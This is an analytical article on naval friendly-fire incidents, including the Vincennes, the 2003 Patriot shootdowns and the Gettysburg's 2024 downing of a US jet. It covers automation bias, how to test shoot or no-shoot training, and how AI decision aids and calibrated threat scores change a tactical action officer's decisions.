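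TADMUS combined these debriefs with other training, so its results don't show how much the debriefs contributed. Other research strongly supports them. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples from many kinds of work and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. Debriefs are also easy to arrange, since a crew can hold one after any exercise or real encounter.

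### From the classroom to combat

Researchers still disagree about when skills carry over to new situations. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to inconsistent definitions of a new situation. For a TAO, a new situation could be a different aircraft, a different ship or the first real attack, and success in one doesn't guarantee success in the others.

Some results on stress training are encouraging. In *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) trained people to do a laboratory task under one kind of stress and found that the benefits lasted when the stressor or the task changed. In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, 30 people who had never flown practised in a flight simulator, and a randomly chosen half also learned to cope with stress while enduring painful cold. All 30 then performed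 a stressful task in a real light aircraft, and those with the stress training flew more smoothly. However, flying smoothly is a very different task from judging what an unidentified aircraft intends.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the crew of the *Vincennes* had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never been in a battle. Instructors can add noise, fatigue, time pressure and a captain who demands answers, but they can't reproduce the fear of dying or of killing the wrong people. They also have to raise the pressure gradually, because too much stress early on can stop people from learning.

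Skills also fade without practice. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that the performance of people who had not used a skill for more than a year had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations on average, and that mental skills faded more than physical ones. The TACT teams took their final test immediately after training, and the critical-thinking officers took theirs the same day or within two weeks. A TAO, however, might not meet an ambiguous aircraft until a year after leaving school. Crews therefore need short, regular practice at sea, particularly in skills they seldom use.

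Crews can also carry expectations from training into situations where they don't fit. The *Vincennes* crew had practised in airspace that airliners were also using, but the approaching aircraft in that exercise was hostile. A former Aegis captain told the Los Angeles Times that the Navy's focus on a war with the Soviet Union had left sailors poorly prepared for the Gulf, where possible attackers mixed with civilian traffic.

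### How to test shoot or no-shoot decisions

A test in which every contact is hostile can't show whether training improved officers' judgment or only made them more willing to fire. In the invented example below, two training methods each raise the share of attackers that officers fire at from 80% to 90%.

| | Attackers fired at | Innocent contacts fired at | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
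| After method A | 90% | 35% | 1.67 |
| After method B | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart. It converts each percentage into its position on a bell curve, written z, and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(share of attackers fired at) − z(share of innocent contacts fired at)

Method A left this figure almost unchanged and only made officers quicker to fire, which a new standing order could have done more cheaply. Method B taught them to recognise attackers. If the test had included only attackers, the two methods would have looked equally good.

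The share of innocent contacts needs to be realistic because people adjust to it. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Officers also adjust to recent events. In one of Cohen and colleagues' scenarios, most trainees held fire when Iranian F-4 fighters flew rapidly towards them. An Iranian boat then attacked the ship, and when similar F-4s approached, most trainees chose to engage, although the rules of engagement applied equally both times. The change may be sensible, since the attack is evidence about Iran's intentions. But the sequence also closely resembles what happened on the *Vincennes*, so a fair test should sometimes make the second group of aircraft harmless.

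*A Performance Assessment Task for Examining Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hall, Volpe and colleagues, 1992) describes a TADMUS program that let the designer choose how many contacts were friendly or hostile, up to 99 in all, and how much of the information about them conflicted. The program had no neutral contact type, so a designer who wanted airliners would have had to add them.

Such a test must be large. Suppose training cuts the share of innocent contacts that officers fire at from 5% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need nearly 600 encounters with innocent contacts in each group, and more if many of them came from the same teams. The whole TACT experiment had 48 runs. A long simulated watch with dozens of contacts would provide the encounters faster than short scenarios with one critical aircraft each, and would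 be more realistic.

### Do officers get enough tactical practice?

Even the best method won't help officers who spend little time on tactics. Nearly two decades after the reserve lieutenant's 1974 letter, Captain Christopher Johnson was still complaining that officers spent too little time on tactics. In *The Surface Navy*, he imagines a frigate captain a month before a deployment to the Persian Gulf. The three department heads will soon stand watch as TAOs, but so far the Navy has judged them on passing inspections, keeping up maintenance and pleasing the squadron staff. The tactical manuals aboard are long, complicated and out of date.

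Johnson thought the Navy was producing technicians who knew how a radar worked but not how well it would detect an incoming missile. He wanted TAOs who would find ways to avoid becoming a target, such as hiding among merchant ships, and he proposed a tactics institute to develop them. His article gives no figures, but it draws on his experience commanding a frigate and running the course for future captains.

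Between 2003 and 2012, according to CIMSEC, the Navy closed its basic school for new surface officers and tried to replace it with computer-based training. McCarthy and colleagues had also wanted computers to teach the basics, but their aim was to free instructors for team exercises.

In June 2015 the Navy created what is now the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center. It trains selected officers as warfare tactics instructors, who teach at schools and aboard ships, much as graduates of the Navy's "Top Gun" school do for fighter squadrons. It also runs advanced exercises in which crews plan, brief, carry out and debrief each event, a cycle similar to the TADMUS debriefs. The center is close to the institute Johnson asked for 22 years earlier.

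Opinions differ on how much has changed. When CIMSEC reprinted Johnson's article, one reader replied that surface tactics were now fine, citing the new center. Another wrote that exercises were so scripted that officers almost never lost, and usually tested one skill at a time. A third called the center a major step but noted that naval aviators had had instructors like the center's for decades. Investigators still found training shortfalls on the *Gettysburg* after it shot down a friendly jet in 2024. Public accounts of the center's exercises give little information about how often approaching aircraft are harmless, or whether instructors count wrongful shots as carefully as missed attackers.

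## Why do crews act on wrong machine information?

Investigators found that the crew of the *Gettysburg* relied too heavily on what its equipment showed. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on the lack of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine didn't flag it, as when a TAO overlooks a missile on the radar display because no alert has sounded. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt despite contrary evidence, for example by firing at a track labelled "missile" that is flying at an airliner's height and speed.

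### The 1999 experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simple flight simulation, eighty students steered, watched gauges and responded when a reading needed action. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid was occasionally wrong, but the gauges were always correct and visible.

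When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Despite the first result, people can still miss fewer events with an aid than without one. If they catch every event the aid announces and miss 41% of the rest, they will do better than people working alone, who miss 3%, as long as the aid overlooks less than about 7% of events (3 divided by 41). The danger is in the events the aid overlooks, because the aid has made people worse at catching them.

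The participants were students with a little practice and nothing at stake, but professionals make the same errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire message that the other instruments didn't support. All of them shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one sign of fire that had not been there. Similarly, some of the *Vincennes*'s crew remembered an altitude that Aegis never recorded before the shot.

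A second person doesn't reliably help either. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone and found both equally prone to omission and commission errors. Training people about automation bias reduced only commission errors, probably because a wrong prompt gives a trained person something to question. In another of their experiments that year, people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy.

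### Experiments with AI advice

The aid in 1999 gave short prompts about gauges, whereas current AI systems can argue fluently for a wrong answer, which may be harder to resist. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received sound advice. All 44 doctors had recently taken a course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output.

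Experience only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. In a 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when an AI system suggested it and 46% of the time when the system suggested a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

People can become less careful about checking a machine when correcting it takes extra work. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check labels that an AI system had suggested. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more of the wrong labels than those who only had to flag errors. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it. In a combat system, agreeing is easier than disagreeing if a watch officer can agree with one keystroke but must justify every disagreement.

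People also fail to use good advice. In an experiment published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the public a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the full description named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35%, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some didn't tell the model about important symptoms. In most conversations the model still mentioned a relevant condition, but many participants didn't include it in their answer.

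Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed them. An operator on the *Stark* similarly switched off the audible missile alarm because it sounded too often.

Teaching officers to distrust machines is therefore a poor general remedy. Suppose a combat system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. A crew that accepts them all makes 50 errors. A more sceptical crew catches 30 of the 50 wrong ones but rejects 5% of the right ones, so it makes about 68 errors. It would make fewer errors than the trusting crew only if it rejected less than about 3% of the right ones. A navy might still prefer the sceptical crew if the 30 errors it caught were shots at airliners and the extra ones were brief delays, but it would not if the right recommendations the crew rejected were missile warnings.

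None of these experiments involved weapons, and most gave people more time than a TAO has. But they show how people can make mistakes with a machine that is usually right. The same problem in the US Army killed three allied airmen in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main long-range air and missile defence system. Its computers classify tracks by how they move, and it can fire automatically or after an operator approves. On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified the second one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired, killing both crew members.

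The system wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew had about a minute to question it. According to the Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the track met all of the system's criteria for such a missile and gave no IFF reply. The criteria were broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado was descending towards an airfield near the battery, so from the radar's position it looked something like an incoming missile.

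The operators followed their rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence, but the British board found those rules too weak to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, writes that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in that area, and that a deliberate pause could have given the system time to reclassify the track. A pause might also have let the crew check the track by other means, though the battery lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture. The jet's IFF had probably failed too.

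Training made crews less likely to pause before acting. The British board found that the crew had practised recognising general threats, but not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that practice battles had so much going on that "all it trains you to do is just react". A crew trained this way might do well against a real missile, but it would have little practice in questioning whether the machine had identified a missile correctly.

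On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" in case the track proved real. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without an order to engage. The crew had misunderstood both the track and the state of its own weapon. Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 had fired a missile at a Patriot radar that was tracking the jet. The missile destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

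The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It found that the system had done well against ballistic missiles, but that IFF had performed poorly and Patriot units had a poor shared picture of the airspace. It also found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

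It also pointed to the numbers of friendly and hostile objects in the sky. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main fighting, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. At an illustrative error rate of one sortie in 10,000, the software would have mistaken about four aircraft for missiles. Added to the nine real missiles, these would have made almost a third of its missile tracks friendly aircraft. Designers had built Patriot's automatic modes for a heavy Soviet attack, in which a missile label would nearly always have been right.

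### A cruiser apart from its strike group

More than twenty years later, the cruiser *Gettysburg* had newer equipment and belonged to a better-connected force. It was responsible for directing air and missile defence for the strike group of the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Investigators attributed the shootdown partly to how rarely the two ships had worked together, according to a report the Navy released in December 2025 with much of the text blacked out.

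The strike group had planned ten days of training together before it deployed in September 2024, but The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two. One strike group official told investigators that nobody had a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. The *Gettysburg* spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. It rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the strike group's first attack on the Houthis.

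The cruiser's crew knew little about that attack. Aircrew from the carrier couldn't remember seeing anyone from the *Gettysburg*'s air-defence staff at the briefing. According to Shukla, the CIC had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the distances at which fighters should hand targets over to ships. The watch team didn't understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

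Command of the air battle was also split. An officer on the carrier controlled the fighters, while the *Gettysburg* controlled the missiles. Both worked by negation, so each could act unless a superior objected. This arrangement depends on a good shared picture, but the equipment that supplied it was failing.

The cruiser had deployed with known problems in IFF, the Link 16 data link, and a network that combines radar measurements from different ships and aircraft. A friendly jet also reports its position and identity over Link 16, so a working link can identify a friend even when IFF doesn't. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day. There were five more in the last five hours, and nobody reported them up the chain of command.

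The strike group's standing orders required every ship to have fully working IFF, so officers on other ships had reason to think that the *Gettysburg* could tell friendly contacts from unknown ones.

### Two missiles in forty seconds

The shootdown took place in the Red Sea early on 22 December local time, when it was still 21 December GMT. The times below are in GMT and come mainly from Shukla and Air Force Times, both of which draw on the Navy's report.

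| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The *Gettysburg* loses Link 16 |
| 18:17 | The carrier launches the strike |
| 18:21 | A radar plane reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft have released their weapons; the radar plane tracks eight more threats, and some of the jets switch to air defence |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 returns |
| 21:51 | All the strike aircraft are back on the carrier |
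| 23:23 | The *Gettysburg* detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 or 23:25 | The cruiser announces that it is engaging, and fires |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires at the second track |

The Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected, with drones and cruise missiles. The captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn that strike jets were now defending the force and called his superiors to express concern. By 21:51 the strike aircraft had landed, but some defensive fighters, the jets refuelling them and the radar plane were still in the air. People on the *Gettysburg* believed all friendly aircraft were back. They may have heard that the strike aircraft had landed and thought this meant all aircraft, though that is an inference from the timeline.

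Several things then made the returning jets harder to recognise. The CIC changed watch, and according to The Washington Times (2025) the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. The cruiser's helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement. The radar plane also had a radar problem. The two jets appeared on the *Gettysburg*'s displays as "unknown", and the team took them for cruise missiles.

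The first jet was preparing to land, flying at 300 knots (about 154 metres per second) at about 2,000 feet, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five miles behind at about 5,000 feet. These figures fit a landing aircraft much better than a sea-skimming missile. The first jet was flying at half the speed of the missile in the earlier time budget and about 150 times as high. Under the crude doctrine statement invented in the section on Aegis, the system would not have fired at either jet. This suggests that the radar was giving the crew useful evidence. It doesn't prove that automatic fire would have been safer, since a real statement might have been broader and some cruise missiles fly high for part of their route.

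The first jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. When it changed course towards them, the two aviators ejected, and rescuers picked them up. The second crew saw the explosion, called Mayday and watched another missile launch. The pilot accelerated and manoeuvred, and the missile's motor burned out shortly before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The Associated Press reported that the ship had stopped the missile, but the aircrew testified that it missed them and then exploded in the water. The difference matters because stopping the missile would have meant that someone on the cruiser had recognised the mistake in time.

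### Nearly five minutes without an order

Information that could have stopped the engagement reached the strike group's staff almost at once. At 23:25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the staff had believed to be a missile. An aviator called over a voice circuit to stop shooting. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but by then the first missile was already in flight.

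TWZ reports that people on the *Gettysburg* either ignored the calls to cease fire or didn't hear them. On the carrier, the battle watch captain, who ran the group's command centre, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

Under command by negation, this silence amounted to consent. A superior could hardly have objected in time to stop the first shot, but the investigation found that the admiral in command should have stopped the second, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This is a demanding standard, since the shots were only about 40 seconds apart. However, an order to hold fire takes a second or two to say, and nobody needed to work out what had happened before giving it.

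The team's poor communication also affected the landing helicopter. Nobody had told its pilots, who were approaching the *Gettysburg* in night-vision goggles, that the ship was about to fire. The first launch flooded their goggles with light. The ship waved the helicopter off, but it was still close by when the second missile launched.

### What the investigators blamed

The report places most of the blame on the captain, Hodges. It found that he had "low situational awareness" and that the CIC team couldn't help him regain it. Most outlets quote the report as calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent". The first wording is more likely, because several reporters quoted it independently and "reasonable" is a common legal standard.

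They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shot. Watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to give forceful backup, but failed to do so. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame for not assessing how much risk had built up in the group.

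Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Air Force Times quotes a more precise phrase, an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This is close to an omission error. Nothing in the public findings suggests that Aegis recommended firing. The crew treated the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft, although it partly reflected the state of the ship's own systems.

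Some accounts understate how much the equipment contributed. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes the IFF malfunction and the money the Navy spent on repairs. The captain's decision and the faults were both causes. The jets would probably have appeared as friendly if the IFF system had been working. Even with the faults, someone might have called the carrier if the crew had known about them.

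The Navy has not said what action it took against each person involved. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that a senior official said the Navy had held people accountable, with measures ranging from removing a watch qualification to procedures under military law. Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, after nearly two years in command, according to the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). Reports that his successor "relieved" him don't mean that the Navy fired him, because it uses that word for every change of command.

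Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer *Cole* when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to know what caused the strike group's aircraft losses and who was held accountable. Disclosure would also help other crews, who can learn less from a decision when the Navy has redacted how people reached it. But witnesses may be more candid if they don't expect to be named publicly, and releasing some details of Aegis would help an enemy.

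### Repairs and retraining

After the shootdown, engineers found that the IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers. A Navy officer told TWZ that it existed "across the board" and that contractors had worked to correct the software. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis faults, but said the work was still under way. More than 30 of its warships took part in the Red Sea fighting over two years, so other crews had presumably fired, or held fire, while their systems had similar faults.

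The Navy also began 15 training initiatives under the center that trains its tactics instructors. The strike group's investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of units, and a new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to ensure that lessons from accidents reach future training. Public accounts don't list the 15 initiatives or measure whether watch teams now recognise friendly aircraft better.

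Shukla adds that the strike group sharply reduced its flying after the shootdown and tightened its missile-defence procedures. This caution is understandable, but it can also make crews more willing to wait when a real missile is coming.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

A crew can act on wrong information because it trusts a bad recommendation or a faulty data feed, or because it misreads correct data. These errors may look the same from outside. When friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, New Lines Magazine asked whether the jets had failed to answer IFF or whether the crew or software at the other end had failed to recognise the answer. A navy that misidentifies the cause could retrain a crew whose equipment was broken, or replace equipment that worked.

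The main problem in the Tornado case was trust in a bad recommendation. The radar tracked a real object, but the software misclassified it based on its movement. The most direct remedy is to narrow the classification criteria, for example by removing missiles that the enemy doesn't have. Crews also need practice with labels that are sometimes wrong, and a rule for which independent fact to check before firing. The rule has to depend on the time available. In the Tornado case, a minute was enough to ask whether anyone had seen an anti-radiation missile in the theatre, but a crew facing a missile five seconds away can only follow the system or ignore it.

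Scepticism helps operators much less when the feed is faulty, because the display they check is itself wrong. The table assumes that 10% of unknown tracks are enemies, that enemies never answer IFF, and that a friendly jet fails to answer a working system 2% of the time. The middle row uses the *Gettysburg*'s eleven failures a day and assumes that each lasted ten minutes. All the other figures are invented.

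| State of the ship's IFF | Friendly jets that appear silent | Probability that a silent track is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 85% |
| Failing eleven times a day | 9.5% | 54% |
| Not working | 100% | 10% |

A crew that doesn't know about the fault will act as if the first row applied. Checking a second source can make this worse. If a friendly jet is also missing from a working data link only 2% of the time, silence on both systems would seem to make the track 99.6% likely to be an enemy. If both systems are down, the true figure is still 10%, so an officer who checked both would be more confident than one who checked neither, but no more likely to be right.

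The remedy is to make the fault visible. A console could show when the ship's IFF last received a correct reply from a known friend, and the crew could test the IFF every few minutes by interrogating their own helicopter. Outgoing watchstanders should have to tell their reliefs about every fault, and the other ships need to know too. While the system is unreliable, the captain can require a call to the carrier before anyone fires at a slow or high track. Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems work, and that known faults call for tighter control. Shukla would also put fighters, missiles and airspace under one authority. A single authority might have planned the night better, but central control depends on the same links that had been failing, and the carrier's staff were slow to act even when they had the information.

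The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data, so more reliable sensors would not have helped them, and teaching them to distrust the system would have done harm. The remedies for misreading are clearer displays, such as the TADMUS altitude line, and crews who check a reading before they announce it.

Real cases combine these faults. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had a broken feed, but it also had the jets' speed and height, and no public evidence suggests that either was wrong. Repairing IFF removes the fault that started the mistake, but it doesn't teach the next team to notice that a "missile" is flying slowly, at 2,000 feet, towards a carrier that is landing aircraft.

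## What do AI recommendations change?

The crew of the *Gettysburg* had to decide for themselves what a missing IFF reply meant. Newer decision aids combine IFF with radar and other data and give the TAO a conclusion, such as "hostile, 94%" or a recommended weapon. Many use machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from past examples. Such a system may be right more often than an Aegis doctrine statement, but when it is wrong, it is harder for the TAO to see why.

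### One jet, two systems

In the earlier Aegis example, a friendly jet returned low and fast with a broken transponder and met all seven conditions for automatic fire. A TAO who reads the doctrine statement can see that five conditions depend on radar measurements and the other two on the missing IFF reply and the label "unknown". A TAO who also knows that IFF is unreliable that day can easily find the weak point.

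Suppose a learned model displays "hostile, 94%" for the same jet. The simplest kind of model might calculate this figure by multiplying odds. With the earlier figures for a working IFF system, the odds of an enemy start at 1 to 9, and silence multiplies them by 50. Low, fast flight is three times as likely from an enemy, which brings the odds to 150 to 9, or 94%. Without the IFF evidence, they would be 3 to 9, or 25%.

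A TAO who sees only "94%" can't tell how much of that figure depends on IFF. A display that added "25% without IFF" would show this. Nobody can read how much each input contributes directly from a neural network, but designers can train a second version without IFF data and show both results.

| Source of the error | Doctrine statement | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty IFF | The TAO can see which conditions use IFF | The score hides it unless the display separates it out |
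| A bad rule | The crew can read the rule before sailing | Someone has to find it by testing many tracks |
| A situation nobody foresaw | The crew can work out what the statement will do | The model may give a confident answer with no basis |

The learned model could also be the one that identifies the jet correctly, because it can use clues that nobody thought to write down, such as small changes in the radar return or the way a pilot corrects a heading. A navy might reasonably prefer a system that makes five errors nobody can explain over one that makes twenty explainable errors, as long as the tests that produced those numbers resemble conditions at sea.

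### Which tasks could AI take on?

*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, divides the process of engaging a target into 28 functions and scores eight AI methods on each. The scores depend on whether a method gives the right kind of output, suits the available data, is as easy to explain as the task requires, and can handle the number of inputs.

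The team's final map included only four methods, all fairly simple. Clustering, which groups similar data, came out best for detecting and tracking contacts. For both identification and weapon selection, the team chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted clues and turns the total into a probability, and association, which finds if-then rules in data. They chose linear regression for ranking threats by urgency. In a separate review of broader techniques, they called combining data from different sensors essential and suggested game theory for modelling an enemy's likely intentions.

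The scores are the team's judgments, not test results. Neural networks often lost points because they are hard to explain. They scored −1 for confirming that a weapon has hit, while clustering scored 4. Methods that a TAO could question therefore score better on the map. A rule found by association is much like a doctrine statement, except that a computer proposed it.

The team's map assigns association to checking the rules of engagement, an entry that deserves more caution. Software can easily check whether an aircraft has crossed a boundary, but hostile intent is a judgment, and rules learned from old cases would repeat whatever earlier officers decided. Scoring each function separately also reveals little about how errors spread. If an aircraft is misidentified, it gets the wrong priority, and the system may then choose a weapon correctly for a target that is itself wrong.

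### What navies have in use

Aegis already includes learned components, according to its maker, Lockheed Martin. The company's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) explains that specialists ashore analyse data from a ship's missions and use it to update a model's "weights", the numbers that determine how it responds to inputs. The updates are partly meant to help the radar distinguish real threats from other tracks. They used to take weeks and now take hours, and the company wants to move the processing aboard ship.

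That speed helps when an enemy introduces a new drone. But new weights can change which tracks look threatening without any change to the certified software, so what a TAO learned about the system last week may no longer be true. Lockheed Martin describes the tests as comprehensive and automated, but gives no error rates.

Language-model assistants are in wide use for other work. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier. NAVWAR's *2025 Year in Review* lists SAILOR, which gives sailors AI answers from the documents of more than 100 Navy systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, which helps headquarters find and choose targets, had reached every US combatant command by early 2026. EdgeRunner AI has Navy authorisation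 to run its assistant on classified networks. These examples do not show that a language model advises any TAO on whether to fire.

In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick, a retired naval officer who works for EdgeRunner, similarly recommends such assistants for modest tasks: maintenance, summarising logs, finding procedures and training. He wants them to work without a satellite link, show their sources and fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice".

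An assistant that cites its sources could still help with a decision to fire. On the *Vincennes*, the identification supervisor failed to find Flight 655 in the airline schedule. A language model could find the flight in a second or two and display the line from the schedule for the supervisor to check. Without that line, the supervisor would have to trust the model's answer or repeat the search.

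### What they are buying, testing and planning

Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that the US Navy bought an AI system for five destroyers in October 2026. The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to find, classify and follow ships and boats, and displays them on the bridge and in the CIC. It is mainly a navigation aid and doesn't deal with aircraft or missiles.

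Several systems closer to weapons control are in trial or development. In August 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a prototype for the US Army's planned defence of Guam. In a simulation, it merged data from Aegis and other systems, examined hundreds of tracks and recommended a weapon for each threat. The company's announcement doesn't include an error rate for the recommendations. According to Peck (2026), the US Navy also tried using AI to analyse sonar during a Pacific exercise.

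Another project aims to add new algorithms to Aegis. *Cognitive Software Algorithms Techniques for Electronic Warfare* (Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program, 2023) describes software from Vadum that predicts how a threat will behave and coordinates missiles with jamming and decoys. The software's demonstrations were due between July and September 2026, but there is no clear public evidence of the results.

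In 2021 the British destroyer *Dragon* and frigate *Lancaster* tested Startle, which alerts operators to possible threats, and Sycoiea, which evaluates threats and matches weapons to them (Royal Navy, 2021). Government Transformation's *UK conducts its largest ever AI trial for the Defence Sector* reports that a larger British trial in 2025 lasted five days and mostly collected data for developing algorithms.

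Other plans are only requests or announcements. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was seeking AI to identify missile threats. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy to ‘out-learn and out-fight any* (2026) describes a Navy strategy that calls for an "AI War Council" by the end of the year. The council would approve in advance how the Navy may change its use of AI in wartime.

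In 2018, Navy SBIR's *Virtual Assistant for Combat System Console Operators Utilizing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* asked companies for an assistant that would let an Aegis operator handle over 50% more tracks and would watch for possible friendly fire. It is unclear whether any ship received one. Such an assistant might have helped the *Gettysburg* six years later, but it might not have if it relied on the same failing IFF.

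### What should a TAO do with "90%"?

A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 tracks that it scores as 90% likely to be hostile, about 90 should turn out to be hostile and 10 harmless.

The TAO still has to decide whether 90% is enough to fire. If a missed attacker is ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, the earlier formula gives a threshold of about 9%, far below 90%. If a wrongful shot is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 91% and the TAO should hold fire. In either case, if three minutes remain and a friendly carrier can answer a question in 20 seconds, the TAO should ask first.

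Good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. If 1% of all tracks are hostile, a system that gives every track a 1% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a missile from an airliner.

A calibrated figure is also an average, which can hide differences between places. Suppose 50 of the 100 tracks scored at 90% were over the open ocean, where 49 were hostile, and 50 were near a coast, where 41 were. The score matches the overall hostile rate of 90%, but the rate was 98% over the open ocean and 82% near the coast. A TAO in the Strait of Hormuz needs the coastal figure.

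The largest errors can come from a change in the base rate. If engineers trained and tested the system on data in which half the tracks were hostile, a score of 90% means that an attacker is nine times as likely as a harmless aircraft to produce the evidence. If only 1 track in 100 is hostile in peacetime, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99 that the track is hostile, a probability of about 8%. The screen still shows 90%, but the true probability is below even the 9% threshold. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but, as in the earlier examples, they may have to guess it.

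Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pose a hypothetical case in which a system is 98% accurate in tests and a trained person is 88% accurate. They doubt that someone under fire would question the machine, or could know whether its better average applies to the target in front of them. The concern is fair, but in such a case the person should usually follow the system unless they have information the system lacks, such as that a sensor has failed.

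### Deception and rare events

Calibration can also fail when an enemy changes tactics. Suppose the system gives a score of 2% to aircraft that climb along an air route and send a civil code. In testing, 20 of 1,000 such aircraft were hostile, so the score was accurate. The enemy then notices that ships ignore these aircraft and sends 80 more attackers the same way. Now 100 of 1,080 are hostile, or about 9%, but the display still shows 2%.

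Jatho and Kroll warn that a learned system will give guidance even when none of the patterns it learned fit the situation. An enemy can also search for small changes to an object or signal that fool the model but wouldn't fool a person. Adding sensors makes deception harder, because a decoy has to match the real object on both radar and infrared, but it also gives the enemy more inputs to manipulate. Jatho and Kroll consider it an open question which effect is stronger.

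Older methods are also vulnerable to deception, since an enemy can evade a doctrine statement or fool people with decoys and false radio calls. An enemy may find a learned model's limits harder to guess, and updating its weights can correct a weakness faster than retraining a fleet's officers. However, an enemy could exploit the updates by flying harmless drones on attack routes until the system learns to ignore them.

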